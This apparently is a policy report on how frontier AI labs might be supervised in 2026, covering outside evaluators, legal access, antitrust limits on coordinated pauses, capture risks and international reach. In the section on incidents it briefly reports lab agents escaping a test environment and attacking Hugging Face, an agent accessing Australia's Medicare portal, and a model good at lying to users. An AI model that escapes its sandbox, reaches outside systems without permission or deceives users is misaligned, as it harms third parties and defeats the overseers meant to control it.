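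The four assessors have much less access than OpenAI's employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of them can use the company's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another, and that only two seem able to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

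Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest others. It can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees may be cautious anyway, because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration.

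These are useful investigations by capable people, but thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which a supervisor would probably want to know first.

### Access by agreement and access by law

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Material it considers a security risk, its intellectual property or technically infeasible to share | Very little |
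| Who decides what to publish | METR, after limited redactions | Apollo, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence | NRC |
| If the company refuses access | METR can make the limits public | Apollo can explain how the limits affected its conclusions | NRC can fine the owner or close the plant |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo simply because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The promise is useful, but Apollo would find it hard to prove a breach. OpenAI could say it withheld a document to protect intellectual property, which covers a great deal at an AI company, and Apollo couldn't check that reason without seeing the document.

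Evaluators who rely on a lab's agreement also have to negotiate their terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on. The labs choose their evaluators, so an organisation that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised far more.

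Government testers have the same weakness when access is voluntary. In September Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release. The decision attracted criticism but broke no law.

A legal right of access works differently because it lets an authority demand information from a lab. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI told his office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

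An attorney general usually acts after the harm is done, though, and may lack the technical staff to interpret what a lab hands over. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers.

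Lab employees would probably be less candid with a supervisor that has legal power. INPO found that utilities spoke more candidly when its reports stayed confidential, and a lab's engineers may likewise tell a METR researcher working beside them things they would not tell an official who can fine their employer. Strong whistleblower protection would help. SB 53 gives some employees such protection, but Kwon and Casper found none in the RAISE Act.

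### What would have brought the 2026 incidents to light sooner

Labs' agents reached outside systems several times in 2026, and the public often learned of it much later.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | Unclear | 23 September, from the prime minister |
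| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic |

Hugging Face made the attack on its systems public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates that discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The company announced its agents' role the next day, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have led to an earlier disclosure.

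A supervisor with the power to make every lab search its logs could have saved a few days. If it had ordered a search on 16 July with a 24-hour deadline, OpenAI might have identified its agents by 17 July. Continuous monitoring of agents under test, with alerts also sent to an on-site inspector, could have revealed the attack while it was under way.

Bonta alleges that before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, a duty to report every escape, including harmless ones, might have led someone to stop the test. OpenAI's new evaluators might not notice a repeat, because the attack took place during a cybersecurity evaluation and METR's first assignment covers a training run, although Apollo will look at some internal use.

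The Medicare case took far longer to become public. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced it between 12 and 16 weeks after the agent's access in June. OpenAI may have found the access while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, since its spokesperson has described such a review and said the company notified the organisations affected.

The right remedy depends on when OpenAI learned of the incident. If it knew in June, a duty to tell the system's owner within 72 hours would have reduced the delay to days. SB 53 would not have required this even if the incident had qualified, because it has developers report to a California state office instead. If OpenAI found out only in August or September, a deadline that starts on discovery would have helped much less.

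Such a deadline also gives a lab little reason to search its agents' records for access to outside systems. A supervisor could correct this by requiring labs to search every week and to notify the systems' owners within 72 hours of finding any access. If the searches worked, every owner would be notified within ten days of the access.

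## What changes when the supervised firms are few and rivals

FINRA supervises about 3,300 brokers, while SAFA would begin with three labs. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects even a compulsory AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. He sees this as an advantage because a supervisor could study each lab closely, whereas Bernie Madoff hid an enormous fraud among thousands of brokers. But each member would have far more influence over the body than any one broker has over FINRA.

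The labs also compete hard. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their nearly weekly releases. In such a market, almost anything a supervisor learns or decides about one lab is worth money to the others.

### What a rival reviewer could learn

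An engineer who tests an unreleased model learns what it can do, where it fails and roughly when it will go on sale. A competitor with that knowledge could bring forward its own launch or copy a useful method.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far avoided this problem by testing each other's models only after release. They ran a joint evaluation in 2025, and Lawfare suggests they may have used only public models because they feared that cooperating on unreleased ones would attract regulators. According to Fladgate, the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement in September 2026 to stress-test each other's commercial models. Each would use the other's API, the interface through which business customers send requests to a model, and would promise not to keep the other's data. A tester with API access sees a model's answers but not how the developer trained it. But customers already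 have the model by the time a rival finds a flaw. Musk has proposed that labs test one another's models before release, which could prevent more harm but would also reveal more to rivals.

A rival profits when a competitor's model fails, so it is eager to test that model but may exaggerate the flaws it finds. Amazon's report helped take Fable 5 off the market within a day, and people still disagree about how serious the flaw was. An industry body could accept findings from competitors but have its own permanent staff reproduce them before acting.

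The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered the same difficulty when it recommended that oil companies create a safety organization like INPO, the nuclear industry's peer body. Most nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate territories, whereas oil companies bid against each other for drilling rights. The commission acknowledged that fear of revealing proprietary information to competitors might make the organization harder to set up. It also noted that nuclear plants used more uniform technology than offshore rigs. It recommended the organization anyway, but as a supplement to a stronger public regulator.

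AI labs are like oil companies in that they are rivals and need secrecy. Their technology may be more like that of nuclear plants, because examiners can run the same cyberattack test on any lab's model. An AI body modeled on INPO could therefore use its own examiners to compare its members fairly easily.

### Failing or expelling a founder

FINRA loses little revenue when it expels a broker. SAFA would lose a founder's dues if it expelled OpenAI, and it could no longer claim to represent the leading labs. Expulsion would also leave OpenAI with less supervision. SAFA's managers would therefore have good reason to forgive a founder for conduct that would get a smaller member expelled.

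A milder penalty would still affect competition. If SAFA advised OpenAI to hold back a model for a month, some business customers would sign annual contracts with Google or Anthropic instead. Because those two companies help to pay for SAFA, even an honest verdict would look suspicious. The three labs may also learn to be too lenient, since they judge one another repeatedly and a lab that is harsh on a rival could expect the same treatment later.

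Thomas's plan for member firms to elect industry governors jointly would help only a little. It could work with a dozen members, but with three, everyone would know whose candidate each governor was.

Verdicts would also interest investors, especially now that Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq. Anyone who knew of a bad result a day early could profit, so the body would have to bar its staff and board members from trading the labs' shares. It would also have to decide when to publish. One precedent is American law, under which the PCAOB keeps its criticism of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to cooperate and keeps it from losing clients immediately. Twelve months would be far too long for a dangerous model already on sale, but a few weeks might be reasonable for a weakness in a lab's internal procedures.

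### When a lab would wait for review

A lab that cared only about profit would wait for a supervisor's review if:

gain from early release < (chance of paying the penalty × penalty) + value of membership

A lab pays the penalty for an early release only if the supervisor detects the release and then imposes the penalty. Detection is easy when a lab sells a model without review, but harder when it uses the model only internally or gives testers a weaker version than the one it plans to sell.

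Suppose a month's lead is worth $500 million in profit to a lab and membership is worth nothing. Suppose also that exclusion from the US market would cost the lab $1 billion in profit a month.

| Penalty | Chance of paying | Expected penalty | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million fine | 100% | $10 million | Releases early |
| $600 million fine | 80% | $480 million | Releases early |
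| Three months' exclusion, costing $3 billion | 20% | $600 million | Waits |
| Three months' exclusion, costing $3 billion | 5% | $150 million | Releases early |

Even if a lab were certain to be fined $10 million, that would be a cheap price for a month's lead, and $10 million is ten times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion at most $600 million, which would deter the lab only if it thought it had at least a five in six chance of paying. A three-month exclusion would deter it if it thought the chance of being excluded was above one in six.

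With the $10 million fine, membership would have to be worth more than $490 million to make the lab wait. It might be worth that much if insurers or federal agencies refused to deal with non-members. SAFA has not announced any fines, so it would rely entirely on the value of membership.

The choice also depends on what rivals do. Suppose a lab that waits while its competitor releases early loses $400 million, and that neither gains or loses a lead if both release early. Under the $10 million fine, releasing early is better by $490 million if the competitor waits and by $390 million if the competitor also releases early, so the lab should release early either way. If the expected penalty is $600 million, waiting is better by $100 million in the first case and $200 million in the second, so the lab can wait without having to trust its competitor to do the same.

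Sometimes rivals fail to pause only because they don't trust each other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one version, both players would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will carry on. A voluntary body could help a great deal in that case, because good inspectors could show each lab that its rivals had really stopped. But inspectors alone would not help in another version, where both players would rather race, or when a larger prize for winning leaves less room for any agreement.

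Labs sometimes give up profit even when they would face no penalty for pursuing it. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found the model was adept at lying to users. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The formula therefore exaggerates the temptation for some labs some of the time. But a supervisor also has to restrain less careful labs, and careful ones that are running out of money.

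### What US antitrust law lets rivals agree on

If all the labs agreed to wait, none would fall behind the others. But antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, so the court doesn't consider the companies' reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output.

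Joint standards are fairly safe under antitrust law. If three labs use the same test for cyberattack ability, customers can compare their models more easily, and each lab still decides for itself what to release and when. Sharing news of a jailbreak is also fairly safe. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that guidance as a useful model for AI, but only for technical warnings. Labs that discussed release dates or spending on training would be much closer to an illegal agreement.

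Felstead shows how the legal risk grows as labs commit more firmly to acting together, using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it. The other labs hear about the failure and stop work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact between the labs, but it still lets one lab's failure hold back another's product. A formal pact carries the most legal risk, because the promises, inspections and penalties that make it effective would also prove to a court that the labs had an agreement.

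In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence that the labs might use, that their agreement protects the public. A professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. The labs' lawyers would still hesitate, because customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times what they lost.

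Four paying subscribers may already have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had colluded to slow AI down. *Big AI*, on the opinion site OpEdNews, says they sued on 18 September and want to represent other customers too. The labs' public statements could help the plaintiffs. For example, Sam Altman said that the industry wanted to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

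Congress has protected some cooperation through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and spares companies triple damages if they notify the government. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that such laws protect the labs only partly.

A statute that required labs to stop at a certain level of danger would mostly remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. FINRA's rules have similar protection because Congress created the system behind them. A public agency therefore has a clear advantage in ordering delays, since it could tell each lab to wait without the labs having to agree with one another. Hassabis's idea of an industry body that coordinates a slowdown would need legal protection first.

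### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei raised the problem publicly on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Three days later, FTC chairman Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. He said this was his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. He suspected that companies asking for both new rules and permission to cooperate may want the rules to keep challengers out.

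In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company, calls the large labs "a cartel by any other name". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest too.

A cartel usually holds back supply to raise prices, so the charge fits a joint slowdown better than shared tests. But a slowdown that bound only the leaders would give Cohere time to catch up. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if everyone else also had to slow down or meet rules they could not afford. Amodei wants the rules to cover companies unwilling to cooperate. That makes sense if the danger is real, because the least careful lab could otherwise overtake the rest, but it would also suit Anthropic commercially.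 His proposal would look much the same whether he was worried about safety, competition or both.

Many people think the labs don't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company didn't need one to discuss safety with Google and Anthropic. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Miller (2026) also believes, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

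One such route is a business review letter. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department and the FTC could also issue general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, and Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has urged them to cover AI safety in any new ones. Neither a letter nor guidance could stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, though a court might find either persuasive.

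The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The existing routes are probably enough for shared tests, incident warnings and auditor accreditation, which are most of what SAFA planned to do in September. They are much less adequate for a joint slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That goes well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations, which makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand.

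SAFA could reduce its legal risk by keeping safety testing separate from members' commercial plans. Its staff could write tests and circulate warnings, but members would not discuss launch dates or training budgets at SAFA, and a lawyer could attend meetings to enforce this. Each lab would decide alone what to do about a bad result. This would make SAFA safer legally but leave it with no way to counter the temptation to release early.

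### Rules that raise rivals' costs

A standards body can harm competitors without any agreement to slow down. In 1980, manufacturers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that the National Electrical Code might be changed to allow plastic pipes. A private association wrote the code, but many state and local governments adopted it as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe manufacturer sued the largest steel pipe producer under the Sherman Act and won in the Supreme Court in 1988.

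SAFA's three founders are all large incumbents, so it would not need 230 recruits. If governments later made its standards law, companies that had no vote would have to follow them.

Thomas is not very worried, because following the rules costs little compared with the billions of dollars already spent on frontier models. He is mostly right about companies already at the frontier. The $970,000 model review from the earlier fee example would add less than 0.1% to the cost of a billion-dollar model, but almost 10% for a company that had spent $10 million on training. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, warns that such burdens would destroy new companies. Exemptions and discounts for small developers would remove much of that danger.

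A rule's content can do more damage to a competitor than its cost. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within an hour. Anthropic could comply fairly cheaply because it runs its models on servers it controls. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights could not comply, because it can't recall the copies. Such a rule has a good safety argument, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model once people have it. But the labs that wrote the rule would also be eliminating cheaper competitors.

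Those competitors are close behind. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open models trailed the best closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but he warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel".

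Thomas would rely on a public supervisor and a comment process to catch unfair rules. Both would help, particularly if the supervisor could reject a rule when a less restrictive one would protect the public just as well. SAFA has neither, but it could at least give smaller and open developers seats on the committees that write its standards, and publish the reasons for any rule those developers opposed.

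### Public supervision of a few large firms

A public agency avoids some of these problems, because its examiners don't work for a competitor and it doesn't need the labs to agree with one another. It would still have to learn from the companies it supervised and recruit from them, and it might hesitate to close a company that much of the economy relied on. The United States has long had these difficulties with auditors and credit-rating agencies.

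Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most large American companies. To inspect these firms' work, the PCAOB needs people who understand large audits, many of whom have worked for one of the four. Staff who leave the PCAOB often return to these firms. After the PCAOB repeatedly found faults in KPMG's work, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff reviewed and revised the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

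An AI agency would have an even smaller pool to recruit from, and its test questions would be as valuable as the PCAOB's lists, because a lab that knew them could train a model to pass. The agency could reduce this risk by dividing its secret tests among several teams, so that nobody who left knew all of them, and by replacing a team's tests whenever one of its members joined a lab.

Punishing a large firm is harder still. In 2002, the Justice Department prosecuted Arthur Andersen, one of the five big auditors, for destroying documents about Enron. Clients left and the firm collapsed, leaving four big auditors. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

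That same year, KPMG admitted helping rich clients evade taxes with fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution rather than put the firm on trial, and KPMG paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting a company can hurt innocent employees and even the national economy. With only four large auditors left, companies that needed an independent one would have had very few alternatives to KPMG.

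Credit-rating agencies are a similar cautionary case. Gomez recalls that the SEC gave three of them official status in 1975 without publishing criteria for anyone else to qualify, and that there were still only three 25 years later. The three later gave top ratings to bonds backed by risky mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez omits that the SEC recognised several other agencies during those 25 years, which then disappeared through mergers. Barriers to entry were therefore only part of the reason so few remained, but he is right that official approval made the three hard to challenge.

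After the crisis, Congress tried to make the rating agencies answer for their mistakes. A July 2010 law exposed them to lawsuits over ratings that appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. S&P, Moody's and Fitch refused to let issuers use their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required some issuers of bonds backed by loans, such as car loans, to include the ratings, so those issuers could not sell their bonds. A day after the law was signed, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not act against it for leaving the ratings out, and they later extended this assurance indefinitely. Three private companies had effectively defeated the liability rule in a day by withholding a service that issuers needed.

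Labs could gain the same kind of power. Cohere already runs AI systems for banks, telephone networks and defence ministries. The government's action against Fable 5 shows that officials can take a model offline quickly, but that model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much harder. Labs would know this, which would lower the chance of paying in the calculation above. A three-month exclusion that would cost a lab $3 billion is a weak threat if the lab sees only a 5% chance of it being imposed.

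A regulator has more credible options if it can punish part of a company's business. In 2015 the SEC barred S&P for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage bond, after finding that S&P had misled investors about its methods. S&P continued to rate everything else, and other agencies rated those bonds. An AI agency could likewise suspend one of a lab's models, block only the model's most dangerous uses, or order the lab to go back to the previous version, all without closing the lab.

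The agency could also prepare customers for a suspension by requiring banks and hospitals that use a frontier model for essential work to keep a second supplier ready and practise switching to it once a year. Von Thun wants rules that make AI products work together, mainly to stop companies from locking customers in. Such rules would also make switching easier, and might require the labs to help each other's customers move. If a bank could change models in a day, the agency would have less reason to hesitate over a suspension, and a lab would have more reason to wait for the agency's review.

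## How far one country's supervisor can reach

The US directive against Fable 5 in June cut off customers worldwide, and no other government had a say in it. At that month's G7 summit, French president Emmanuel Macron called the directive a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Even with its full enforcement powers, the European Commission could have removed Fable 5 only from the European market. A supervisor's reach depends on whether a lab is based in its country, trains its models there or sells them there.

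### Headquarters, data centres and customers

A government has the most power over a lab based in its territory. It can demand documents, question managers, inspect how the lab uses models internally and forbid it to sell a model anywhere. Two countries could claim authority over some labs, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

A government can also regulate training within its borders, for example by requiring data centres to report or refuse very large training runs. Such rules cover foreign labs that rent computers there, and they can stop a dangerous model before it exists. The United States is well placed to do this because it has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% in China and 5% in the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But a lab can copy a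 finished model's files to another country and keep improving the model there.

The EU reaches foreign developers mainly by setting conditions for access to its market. Its AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and those outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative inside it. An American lab with many European customers will usually comply, but it can also withhold a model. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation in the EU. Control over market access also does little about models that a lab uses only internally.

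| | Where the firm is based | Where it trains | Where it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lab selling in Europe | US can reach the whole company | US can stop training on its territory | EU can set conditions or block sales in Europe |
| Chinese lab selling in the US | China can reach the whole company | Usually China, though the US can restrict chips | US can bar sales and American hosting |
| Model anyone can download | Home government can stop publication in advance | Host country can stop the training run | Any country can act against businesses that offer the model, but not against every copy |

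### Models anyone can download

No authority can recall published weights, as TechCentral points out, but a supervisor can still forbid cloud companies to host the model. This helps because the largest models need more computing power than most people own. But a criminal group could rent computers in another country, and whoever runs a copy can remove its safeguards.

Mozilla estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by just over four months. With that lag, a downloadable model about as capable as Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, would have appeared around the middle of October, without the classifiers that Anthropic and the government spent two weeks negotiating over. The estimate covers models in general, and open models may be further behind in a particular skill such as finding software flaws. But if the estimate is roughly right, blocking a closed American model delays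 public access to its abilities by only about four months.

Those months are still useful because a supervisor that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model learns what open models may soon be able to do, and can tell software companies which weaknesses to fix first. Open models are also easier to examine after release because a tester doesn't need the developer's permission, so CAISI can assess open Chinese models.

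Only the developer's home government can reliably demand tests before a model's weights are published. A strict American agency could therefore stop Meta from publishing dangerous weights, but it would depend on the Chinese government to stop Zhipu.

### Contracts and legal orders

An industry body could cross borders without a treaty. SAFA could offer the same membership contract to Mistral in Paris and DeepSeek in Hangzhou as to OpenAI, and the contract could let its examiners into offices in all three countries. Nuclear operators did something similar in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators along much the same lines as INPO. American and Soviet operators both joined during the Cold War and agreed to have experts from other countries review their plants. The precedent is encouraging, although American and Soviet utilities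 did not compete for the same customers, as AI developers do.

Contract penalties can also be easier to collect abroad than government fines. More than 170 countries, including China and the United States, have joined a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. If a lab agreed in its contract to pay for breaking SAFA's rules, SAFA might be able to collect the money in the lab's own country. Courts usually refuse to collect a foreign government's fines, so a public agency needs the company to have property or business in its jurisdiction.

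A contract binds only the labs that sign it. Because so many leading labs are American, a US agency could compel most frontier developers without foreign help. An agency in Canada or Japan would have to rely much more on its power over sales in its own market.

### What an American body could require of Chinese developers

Hassabis's framework is meant to cover models of any origin, but TechCentral notes that it doesn't explain how an American body would make DeepSeek or Zhipu submit theirs.

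One way to reach foreign companies is to make access to the home market depend on inspection, as the US did with auditing. For years China refused to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect Chinese audit firms. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if their auditors went uninspected for three years. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the PCAOB reported that it had full access. Congress could likewise bar a Chinese model from the US market until it passed a test. The Commerce Department already has some power to exclude foreign technology, which it used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans.

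The threat worked in auditing because Chinese companies stood to lose a lot of money. In the earlier example, a month's lead was worth $500 million to a lab. A Chinese lab that made $5 billion a year in profit from American customers would probably give up that lead to keep them, but one that made $20 million would leave the American market. Zhipu publishes its latest model openly, and its founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access. Exclusion might cost such a company little, and Americans could still download its models.

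Chinese developers would also distrust the testers. SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for, would be asking DeepSeek to hand over an unreleased model, and none of those three would give a model to a similar body in Beijing. A public agency would not be funded by DeepSeek's competitors, but Chinese developers would still be suspicious because CAISI works with American intelligence agencies. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television has accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI.

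An American body could hope to test Chinese products that companies sell or host in the United States, but it would learn very little about how Chinese labs train their models or use them internally.

Export controls on chips give Washington more leverage. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in other countries' data centres, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

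Belfield would use the same power to get countries to supervise their labs. An international agency would certify each country's system of regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. A registry would give each chip an identity number, and inspectors would check at random that chips were where their owners claimed. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

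Today's chip controls work differently, because China can't get them lifted by supervising its labs well. The controls may slow Chinese labs down, but they give Beijing no reason to test models more strictly. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which would eventually leave Belfield's scheme with less to offer.

### How aviation and banking join national supervisors

Aviation regulators accept much of one another's work instead of repeating it. When Boeing designs an airliner, the FAA certifies it first. The EU's aviation agency then issues its own certificate under an agreement in force since 2011. It relies on the FAA's findings for routine matters and concentrates on features that are new or that the two sides' rules treat differently. The FAA does the same for Airbus designs.

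Whether regulators can rely on each other's approvals depends on having similar standards and on each trusting the other to apply them. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators found serious weaknesses in the FAA's certification of the aircraft, much of which the agency had delegated to Boeing. The European regulator then insisted on its own review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft about ten weeks after the FAA did.

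AI regulators have no equivalent of an aircraft certificate that they could accept from another country. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but they have no common benchmark. A test in one country may also miss problems that matter in another. Singapore's AI Safety Institute checks whether safeguards still work in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. An Indonesian supervisor could reasonably want to see those results before relying on American tests run in English.

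Private testers can take part in mutual acceptance if a government vouches for them. Since 1998 an agreement between the United States and the EU has let private American laboratories check some telecoms equipment against European rules, once the US government has designated them. Auditors accredited by SAFA could check AI against foreign rules in the same way, but SAFA has no public authority behind it to designate them.

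Bank supervisors have a looser arrangement. An international bank has a home supervisor in the country where it is headquartered and a host supervisor in each other country where it operates. For the largest banks, these supervisors meet in a supervisory college, which the home supervisor usually chairs. They compare their views of the bank's risks, coordinate inspections and plan for a crisis, all under confidentiality agreements. Colleges outside the EU generally can't give a bank orders, so each supervisor still acts under its own country's law.

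Colleges of supervisors can fail badly. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its legal home in Luxembourg and ran much of its business from London. Supervisors from several countries formed a college for it in the late 1980s, but the bank's enormous fraud continued until they closed it in 1991. Even with the college, no single supervisor was responsible for the whole group.

A college would suit AI better than mutual acceptance, because its members could apply different rules to the same lab. A college for OpenAI might include the European Commission, UK AISI and a Japanese agency. The US representative would have to chair it, and at present that would probably be CAISI. Like UK AISI, CAISI sees only what the labs agree to show it.

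Some other parts of cross-border supervision already exist. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. British and American testers jointly evaluated OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2024, and an international network of government testing bodies already compares methods. These bodies mostly lack permission to show one another what a lab has told them in confidence. A lab could grant that permission by contract now, though it could also withdraw it.

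### What governments agreed in 2026

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that 21 countries support it, and the European Commission's president also signed. The signatories ask developers to accept mandatory tests before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a danger threshold.

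The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, so it lacks the support of the governments with the most direct authority over the leading labs. The next day, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

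Britain had a particular reason to hold back. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who wanted it to sign, said the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because UK AISI had special access to American models (Nation.Cymru, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). But that access already looked unreliable, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute the same month.

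A few weeks before the statement, every G20 member had endorsed the "Carolina Principles", an American document that urges governments not to create new regulators for AI. Business Standard reports that the principles are non-binding. Germany, Canada, South Africa and Australia still went on to sign the call to explore a new international institution, and in November Australia announced plans for a regulator of its own.

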